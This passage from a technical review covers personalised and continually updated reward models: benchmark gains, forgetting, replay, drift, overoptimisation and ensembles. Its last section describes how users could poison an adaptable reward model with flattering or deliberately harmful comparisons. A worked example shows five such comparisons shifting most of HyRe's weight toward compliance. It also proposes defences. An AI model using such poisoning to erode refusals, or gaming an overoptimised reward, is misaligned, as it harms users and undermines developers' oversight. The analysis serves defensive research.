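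| Version of PersonalLLM | Pooled model | Personalised model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues, similar users | 93.1 | 96.1 | 3 |
| Bose and colleagues, very different users | 86.4 | 93.3 | 7 |
| Wang, Zhao and colleagues | 48.8 | 61.3 | 12 |

The first two rows use LoRe on unseen users and the last uses P-TTT on both seen and unseen users, so the methods account for some of the difference. Still, the pooled baselines in two studies of the same benchmark differ by more than 40 points.

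A little arithmetic shows how disagreement and noise limit the possible gain. Let q be the share of pairs on which a person's settled preference differs from the majority's, and let e be the chance that the person's label is a slip. An ideal pooled model is right on (1 − q)(1 − e) + qe of the labels, and an ideal personal model on 1 − e. The difference is

q(1 − 2e).

Two artificial users who disagree on every pair and never slip have a q of 0.5 and an e of 0, so perfect personalisation would add 50 points. In the small retest study described at the start, people repeated 68% of their own choices. If slips are independent, e is 0.2, and with a q of 0.1, perfect personalisation would add 6 points.

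A handful of labels won't achieve perfect personalisation, because most of them are uninformative. If a person disagrees with the majority on one pair in ten, four randomly chosen pairs have a 66% chance of including no such disagreement. With 50 pairs the chance is 0.5%, which may partly explain why the gains are larger on Reddit than on PRISM. On the two-type dataset, nearly every label helps to identify the user. A developer who can choose what to ask should pick pairs on which people are known to differ. HyRe has an optional version of this, in which the next pair to label is the one on which its heads' predictions differ most.

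Nobody knows q for PRISM. If its users slip as often as those in the retest study, an ideal personal model would reach 80%, about 16 points more than the pooled model's 64.2%. Part of that gap must be ordinary error by the reward model, which a better backbone could reduce. But *P-GenRM* (2026) reports that on a benchmark built from PRISM, a fine-tuned pooled model scored 63.3% with eight billion parameters and 63.4% with 70 billion. On a similar benchmark from the website Chatbot Arena, the larger model scored higher, 71.1% against 67.2%, although the standard errors are around two points. A more capable backbone therefore does not seem to be enough to close the gap on PRISM. Its users may differ substantially in ways that a few noisy labels cannot reveal.

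A pooled model may also already capture some of the differences between PRISM's users, because people in live conversations write their own prompts. A question about a particular religion or a child's homework hints at who is asking.

### The pooled model can decide the result

Bose and colleagues report a larger gain on real people than other studies do, with LoRe scoring 71.0% on unseen PRISM users and their pooled model 61.0%. When Cai and colleagues ran LoRe on the same dataset, with the same numbers of users and also over 20 splits, it scored 63.1%, below their pooled model. Neither paper explains the eight-point difference between the two LoRe scores, so the ten-point gain should count for little until someone reproduces it.

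Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, ran several of these methods again. With theirs, there are three sets of results for unseen Reddit annotators, all with 100 comparisons per training user:

| Study | Pooled model | LoRe | Meta Reward Modeling | LoRe's gain over pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | 60.0 | 66.2 | – | 6.2 |
| Cai and colleagues | 67.8 | 68.6 | 69.0 or 69.6 | 0.8 |
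| Xu and colleagues | 64.3 | 68.4 | 69.8 | 4.1 |

The personalised methods score much the same from study to study, whereas the pooled model's scores vary by almost eight points. In Xu and colleagues' results, the pooled model scored slightly below the original reward model (64.6%), which had not been trained on the Reddit annotators' choices. On another dataset, with artificial users who weigh people's ratings of responses differently, the pooled model scored 63.2% and the original reward model 67.4%, so training on the new comparisons had made it worse. Meta Reward Modeling scored 70.9% there, nearly eight points above the pooled model but only 3.5 above the original reward model. A paper that claims a large benefit from personalisation should at least show that its pooled model beats the reward model it started from.

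On real Chatbot Arena users who each gave 12 comparisons, Meta Reward Modeling scored 77.2%, the pooled model 78.1% and LoRe 78.4%. Scores varied by up to three points between the five runs, so these results can't rank the methods, but they don't support the idea that meta-learned weights reliably help.

Xu and colleagues' own method scored 81.0% on the same users by also training on unlabelled responses. It provisionally labels each of these responses as good or bad for each user, which requires comparing scores across prompts. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't make those scores comparable, because it depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. For example, scores of 101 and 100 on one prompt and 1 and 0 on another rank both pairs correctly, yet the rejected answer to the first prompt scores far above the preferred answer to the second. The researchers therefore add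 a penalty that pulls the average of each labelled pair's two scores towards zero. They then estimate, separately for each user, how likely the user is to choose a response with a given score, and keep only the confident labels.

The method uses the same kind of weighted sum as LoRe, so the 2.6-point difference on Chatbot Arena comes from the extra training signal and how it is used. On Reddit, the method beat Meta Reward Modeling by just 0.3 points. Provisional labels add no new facts about a person and repeat any mistake in the first fit, so it would be useful to test the method with four comparisons instead of 12.

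### Personalising the policy directly

Few-shot preference optimisation, or FSPO, applies the in-context approach to the policy. Singh and colleagues train a three-billion-parameter language model on choices from many artificial users. They give the model several of one user's choices and a new question, then train it to assign a higher probability to the answer that user would prefer. The method uses no separate reward model.

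Their artificial users are closer to ordinary people, with descriptions such as a 30-year-old from California who likes to travel with family. A language model labels which answer each user would prefer. At first these labels were nearly random, because a description with no information about food gives no basis for choosing between a vegan recipe and a steakhouse. The researchers added details until the labels became consistent. The labels' average entropy, a measure of unpredictability, fell from 0.64 to 0.13 nats. For a single repeated choice, that is equivalent to going from a 66–34 split to a 97–3 split. The researchers also generated new data when users disagreed too much, so that what the model learned from one user would help somewhat with the next.

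The trained model then answered questions from 50 real people after seeing some of their choices. They preferred its answers to the original language model's 68% of the time, and to those of a model trained to imitate a variety of answers 72% of the time. This is encouraging evidence that training on artificial users can carry over to real ones. But neither comparison model had received preference training on the artificial users' choices. In the tests with artificial users, a model given ordinary preference training with no personal information beat the original model 72.4% of the time, compared with 82.6% for FSPO. Some of the 68% in the human study therefore probably reflects answers that most people would like better, rather than personalization.

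## What else changes when a reward model is updated on new preferences?

Most of the experiments so far measured how well an adapted reward model predicts the new comparisons. But an update also changes how the model scores other responses, and it can reverse preferences the model learned earlier. Higher accuracy on a fixed test set does not always lead to a better policy.

### Forgetting an old preference

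Lee, Williams and colleagues give a clear example in their paper on HyRe, the method that reweights many small heads. They fine-tuned one reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and another on its harmlessness comparisons, then tested both models on both kinds:

| Reward model | Accuracy on helpfulness | Accuracy on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 68.0 | 52.2 |
| Fine-tuned on helpfulness | 73.0 | 32.6 |
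| Fine-tuned on harmlessness | 32.1 | 73.3 |

Training on helpfulness gained 5 points on helpfulness and lost almost 20 on harmlessness. Training on harmlessness gained 21 points and lost 36.

A model that had lost all information about harmlessness would score about 50%. A score of 32.6% means the model is systematically wrong, and reversing all its choices would give 67.4%. Many of the harmlessness prompts try to provoke a harmful answer, so the preferred response often refuses. In the helpfulness comparisons, the preferred response usually does more of what the user asked. A model that scored answers only by how fully they comply would almost exactly reproduce the second row of the table if the more compliant answer won 73% of the helpfulness comparisons and 33% of the harmlessness ones.

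One reward model could satisfy both helpfulness and harmlessness labels, because the prompt usually shows which standard applies. For example, the model should favor a full answer to a request for a soup recipe but not to a request for help with a burglary. But training on helpfulness comparisons alone does little to preserve that distinction.

Lee and colleagues say only that they fine-tuned on each training set, so these runs may not have updated every parameter. The result probably doesn't depend on this, because if the backbone's vectors already represent compliance, training the head alone could reverse the weight on it. Limiting the number of trainable parameters therefore won't necessarily prevent this kind of forgetting.

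HyRe improved less on the target preference than fine-tuning did, but its accuracy on the other preference stayed the same or rose slightly. HyRe can only reweight heads that all learned from the same general preference data, so a complete reversal is less likely.

### Ways to keep old preferences

The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes old comparisons into the new training data. A small share may be enough. Lee and colleagues adapted HyRe to labels from two RewardBench datasets, one of maths solutions and one of innocent questions that sound dangerous. With labels only from the innocent questions, accuracy was 88.3% on those questions and 72.6% on maths. When a tenth of the labels came from the maths dataset, maths accuracy rose to 98.9% and accuracy on the innocent questions fell to 86.6%. This test reweighted heads without fine-tuning the network, but replay should probably also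 work for full fine-tuning because, under the earlier gradient formula, old pairs gain influence as the model starts to get them wrong.

Another method uses old pairs only to block harmful updates. *HPSv3++* (2026) describes a reward model for generated images that uses this method, called orthogonal gradient descent. Each training step computes one gradient, g, on new pairs and another, h, on old pairs. If the two gradients conflict, meaning that their dot product g·h is negative, the method replaces g with

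g − (g·h / ‖h‖²) h.

For example, if g is (2, −1) and h is (0, 1), following g would increase the loss on the old pairs. The formula changes g to (2, 0), which leaves that loss unchanged to a first approximation. Replay goes further by continuing to train the model on the old pairs.

Updating all the parameters of an eight-billion-parameter model on about 191,000 new pairs lowered accuracy on the old benchmark only from 77.6% to 76.5%. Accuracy on the new comparisons rose from 67.2% to 74.7% for aesthetic quality and from 67.4% to 79.8% for how well images follow the prompt. Full fine-tuning can therefore add new preferences with little loss of accuracy on old ones. It is unclear how much the projection helped, because the ablations do not include ordinary fine-tuning on the same pairs. With a very low learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and only one epoch of training, there might have been little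 forgetting even without the projection.

Regularisation, which penalises changes to the model, is attractive when the old data are no longer available. But *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that a common penalty did not reduce forgetting in policies that handle images and text, and made them worse at learning new tasks. The penalty measured how much the policy's behaviour changed on the current task, which is a poor guide to its behaviour on earlier tasks unless the tasks are similar. For a reward model, penalising changes in the scores of old responses would probably work better. This requires keeping the responses and their original scores, but not the human labels.

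Adapters are another option. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman and colleagues trained language models on code and maths, then measured how well they kept other abilities. Higher scores mean less forgetting:

| Training data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Code, plain text | 0.545 | 0.617 (rank 256) |
| Code, prompts with answers | 0.414 | 0.509 (rank 64) |
| Maths, plain text | 0.613 | 0.616 (rank 256) |
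| Maths, prompts with answers | 0.559 | 0.567 (rank 256) |

LoRA forgot much less on code, but at rank 256 it had almost no advantage on maths. In the tests by Shuttleworth and colleagues described earlier, LoRA usually forgot less even at equal accuracy on the new task, which suggests that it doesn't forget less only because it learns less. But they also found learning rates and values of the scale α at which LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning, with almost the same accuracy on the new task. A developer who picks settings only by accuracy on new comparisons could miss this extra forgetting.

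None of these tests used reward models, and the abilities they measured did not directly conflict with the new task. When goals conflict as directly as helpfulness and harmlessness do, even a rank-1 adapter could probably reverse a preference. The more dependable advantage of an adapter is that the developer can remove it to restore the old model.

### When the policy's answers drift

A reward model gets worse on current data, even if nobody changes it, when the policy starts to write answers unlike those in the training comparisons. This drift differs from forgetting, which makes the model worse on old data.

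Meta dealt with drift by continually collecting new labels. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that annotators supplied comparisons in weekly batches, and that the team gathered new ones with the latest chatbot before each new round of tuning. It warns that a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade without such data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of this process. In each round, the team trained the reward model on all the preference data collected so far, which amounts to replay, but trained the policy only on the latest batches.

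*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared ways of using the labels from several rounds. In each of four rounds, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions, and a reward model with seven billion parameters labelled the answers in place of humans. The researchers then trained a much smaller reward model (70 million parameters in the main tests) and used it to train the policy. Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds produced the best policies. Training it on a sample from all rounds, no larger than one round's data, worked only slightly better than using the newest labels alone. Most of the benefit of keeping old labels therefore seems to come from having more data, not from covering earlier policies.

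Wolf and colleagues started every reward model from the same language model. Their results support retraining on all the labels collected so far, but they did not test continuing to train the previous reward model on new labels, which takes less compute. Retraining on all the labels takes more compute each round. Over four equal rounds, it processes ten rounds' worth of labels, while training only on new labels processes four.

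### Adapting without new labels

Dou, Liu and colleagues, in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, a paper from the 2025 AAAI conference, propose a way to adapt to drift without asking people for more comparisons. Their method, MetaRM, needs only the old preference pairs and unlabelled answers from the current policy. It alternates between two steps:

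1. **Spread the scores of new answers.** The current policy writes k answers to each prompt. The method measures how far apart their scores are with

   J = (2/k²) Σ σ(|rᵢ − rⱼ|),

   where the sum runs over all pairs of answers. It then makes a temporary copy of the parameters that increases J slightly: θ′ = θ + η∇J(θ).

2. **Train on old labels.** The method computes the Bradley–Terry gradient on old preference pairs using the temporary copy, but applies it to the original parameters: θ ← θ − α∇L(θ′). It then discards the copy.

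With five answers per prompt, as in the experiments, J is 0.4 when all the scores are equal and approaches 0.8 as they move apart. The formulas treat the reward model's parameters as a whole, so MetaRM is a form of full fine-tuning in which new answers influence what the model learns from old labels. Its structure resembles first-order MAML, except that the temporary step uses no human preferences.

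Dou and colleagues argue that this makes the model learn more from old pairs that also help it to distinguish new answers. But discarding the temporary step has a less obvious effect than they suggest. Suppose a single parameter θ scales all the scores, the loss on old labels is ½(θ − 1)², and the temporary step always adds 0.2 to θ. Ordinary training ends at θ = 1. MetaRM ends when the temporary copy equals 1, so θ is only 0.8, and the scores of new answers are closer together than after ordinary training. A real network is far more complicated, and the researchers did measure a wider spread after MetaRM, but the method does not guarantee one.

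A wider spread of scores isn't necessarily better, either. J contains no information about which answer people prefer, so the temporary step strengthens the current ranking even when that ranking is wrong. Some narrowing of the scores may also be correct. In the harmlessness experiments, a measure of how similar the policy's answers are rose from 0.07 before ordinary reinforcement learning to 0.47 afterwards. If the answers really are more alike, their scores should be closer together.

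The policies improved over several rounds. This table shows how often human judges preferred the trained policy, and how often they preferred the original, on 100 prompts per task. The rest were ties.

| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 to 20 | 44 to 17 | 54 to 30 |
| 2 | 63 to 9 | 65 to 8 | 57 to 31 |
| 3 | 72 to 6 | 69 to 2 | 63 to 22 |
| 4 | 68 to 5 | 65 to 12 | 77 to 16 |
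| 5 | – | – | 69 to 19 |

The best MetaRM policies also beat policies from ordinary reinforcement learning, by 58 to 18 on harmlessness, 67 to 5 on helpfulness and 54 to 27 on summarisation. However, the researchers picked the best round for each task. Part of the gain could come from the extra rounds, because no baseline used several rounds with a reward model retrained in the ordinary way. Changing η from 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁵ made little difference, which could mean that the method is robust or that the temporary step has little effect.

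The image study tests the effect of spreading scores more directly. Training only to increase the spread on unlabelled images left accuracy on the old benchmark roughly unchanged, at about 77.5% for 3,000 steps, while training to reduce the spread lowered it from 77.3% to 75.5%.

*HPSv3++* combines this objective with others in a second training stage, which raised accuracy on the old benchmark from 76.5% to 86.7%. One of the other objectives trains the model to rank images from different generators, which may explain much of the gain if the benchmark also makes such comparisons. The final model also receives the stage of reinforcement learning as an input, and its training encourages a wider spread at later stages. Changing only this input while keeping the images fixed increased the spread in 98.3% of groups. The wider spread is therefore partly built in, and is not evidence that the model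 distinguishes late-stage images better.

### Does higher accuracy give a better policy?

A simple calculation shows why higher accuracy should help. In best-of-n sampling, a policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Suppose that the scores and the true quality of the answers together follow a bell-shaped (normal) distribution. If the reward model ranks random pairs correctly with probability a, it achieves a fraction

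sin(π(a − ½))

of the improvement that a perfect reward model would achieve. This gives 31% of the possible improvement at 60% accuracy, 59% at 70% and 81% at 80%. Here accuracy means agreement with true quality, not with noisy labels.

The calculation assumes that the reward model's errors are similar for all answers. Reinforcement learning tends to break this assumption because it finds unusual answers that the reward model scores too highly. This leads to overoptimisation, the problem mentioned at the start, in which the score keeps rising while quality levels off or falls.

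The image experiments show what this looks like. The researchers trained an image generator, FLUX.1-dev, with the original reward model and with the updated one. They also measured GenEval, a benchmark that tests how well images combine the elements of a prompt:

| Training step | GenEval, original reward model | GenEval, updated reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.870 | 0.870 |
| 100 | 0.878 | 0.876 |
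| 200 | 0.893 | 0.887 |
| 300 | 0.880 | 0.904 |
| 400 | 0.870 | 0.908 |
| 500 | 0.825 | 0.903 |

With the original reward model, GenEval peaked at step 200 and ended below its starting value, while an older learned preference score rose at every measurement. With the updated reward model, GenEval peaked later and barely fell afterwards. However, CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, fell more with the updated model (from 0.271 to 0.246) than with the original (from 0.271 to 0.263).

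For another generator, Qwen-Image, human judges preferred images from the version trained with the updated reward model in 77.5% of comparisons over 100 prompts. The updated reward model had a newer backbone, new data and new training methods, so the result supports these changes together but can't be attributed to any one of them.

Wolf and colleagues found a similar pattern with text. When they let the policy move far from its starting point, the first round's reward model led to policies with negative true scores (as measured by the simulated labeller). Retrained reward models kept the true scores positive. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds, and most methods improved little after the third. Restarting each round of policy training from the original policy was the most reliable choice, whereas a policy that had already overoptimised often failed to recover, even with a better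 reward model.

Accuracy on old comparisons can miss these differences because it can't show how a reward model will rank the new responses a policy produces in later training. MetaRM's reward models were about as accurate on held-out pairs as ordinary ones, yet policies trained with them won more often. In the *RewardBench 2* experiments described earlier, reward models with very different benchmark scores produced almost equally good policies, provided they came from the policy's own model family.

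For personal preferences, the test set may also measure the wrong thing. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) used reward models to pick the best of up to 64 texts on nine personalisation datasets. A ranking model trained for personalisation beat four strong general reward models on all nine. The best general model achieved at most 23% of the improvement available to a perfect selector. The study measured quality by word overlap with a reference text, which is only a rough guide to what a person prefers.

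*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that the best model it tested, Gemini 3 Flash, did not exceed 76% accuracy in any domain. Larger models were not always better. For example, a 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model beat the 20-billion-parameter version in all three domains.

Checking whether a personalised policy has improved is also hard. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models trained on people's ratings of personalised responses had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings, roughly the same as strong language models used as judges. Under the bell-curve assumption, that corresponds to about 60% pairwise accuracy. Trained human annotators agreed with each other only moderately, so the user's own judgement would be a better test.

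Lee and colleagues tested whether HyRe's gains in accuracy lead to better choices among existing summaries that people had already rated. A random choice would win 50% of the time:

| Labels used to adapt HyRe | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None (all heads weighted equally) | 61.4 |
| 1 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 61.7 |
| 4 | 62.4 |
| 8 | 63.1 |
| 16 | 63.5 |

Adaptation with 16 labels added 2.1 points to the 11.4 that the unadapted heads had already gained over random choice. The improvement from adaptation is small but probably real, since the test had over 4,000 comparisons. But picking from a fixed set of summaries optimises against a reward model much less strongly than reinforcement learning does, so HyRe could still be vulnerable to overoptimisation.

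There is even less evidence on how LoRA reward models affect policies, because Sidahmed and colleagues kept the reward model fixed when they compared ways of training policies.

### Combining several reward models

Averaging the scores of several reward models can reduce overoptimisation, because an answer that one model overrates may not be overrated by the others. In the bell-curve example, a reward model with 75% accuracy achieves 71% of the possible improvement. Averaging three such models would raise this to 87% if their errors were independent. Real reward models often share a backbone and training data, so they also share errors that averaging does not remove.

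Zhang and colleagues compared three kinds of ensemble, each with three members:

- three separate reward models, each with its own fully trained backbone
- three heads on one shared backbone
- three heads on one shared backbone, each with its own LoRA adapter.

The adapters let the ensemble members differ more than separate heads alone would, without storing three backbones. In best-of-n tests, the LoRA ensemble and the three separate models performed best, and all the ensembles beat a single reward model. This is some of the closest available evidence that LoRA reward models can select answers as well as fully trained ones, but it covers only adapters trained after the initial full update of the backbone described earlier.

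The LoRA ensemble also did best in reinforcement learning, where the team could not run three separate models. It scored 4.35 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, compared with 4.20 for the ensemble of heads. The reported uncertainties are 0.12 and 0.10, so the difference could be due to chance.

An ensemble can also be made more conservative by lowering an answer's score when the member models score it differently. Zhang and colleagues tried subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the average score and found this performed about as well as the plain average.

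Combining reward models from different rounds of training is less promising. Wolf and colleagues found no clear benefit over using only the latest model when the reward models had 70 million parameters. With 160 million parameters, averaging the models' scores or taking the lowest score came close to retraining on all the data. Larger reward models might benefit more, but an ensemble of them would also take more compute to run.

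### When users supply the examples

A reward model that adapts to a user's choices may learn to reward behaviour the developer doesn't want. Someone who consistently picks answers that agree with them could get a reward model that favours flattery. Someone else could deliberately choose harmful answers to weaken the model's preference for refusals. The model fine-tuned on helpfulness became much worse at judging harmlessness even though it learned only from ordinary requests.

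A few examples can have a large effect. Suppose 10 of HyRe's 100 heads favour complying with dangerous requests and the other 90 favour refusing. If a user supplies five comparisons in which the dangerous answer wins, the ten heads make no mistakes and the others make five each, so the ten receive 94% of the total weight. HyRe can't learn a harmful preference that none of its heads has, but full fine-tuning or a LoRA adapter could.

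Lee and colleagues suggest filtering the examples for known harmful content and restricting the kinds of feedback users can give. They also point out that HyRe's weights and examples are explicit, so a developer can record and audit them. A fully fine-tuned model is harder to audit, because a preference for flattery is hard to detect in billions of changed parameters. Filtering would probably catch dangerous requests more reliably than flattery, since each flattering answer may look harmless by itself.

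Replay could be another safeguard. If the developer adds five fixed safety comparisons to the example above, each of the ten dangerous heads gets all five wrong and the other 90 get them all right. All 100 heads then have the same total mistakes, so the dangerous ones fall back to 10% of the weight. A user who supplied more harmful examples could still outweigh the safety comparisons, so the developer would need to limit how much the user's choices count.

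A stricter approach would adapt only the part of the score that concerns taste, such as length and tone, and keep a separate safety score that users cannot change. Testing every adapted model on a fixed set of dangerous requests and flattering answers would also help detect problems before the model trains a policy. Separate versions for each user limit some of the damage, because one person's labels cannot change the scores of other people's answers. In a pooled model, a coordinated group could shift the scores for everyone.
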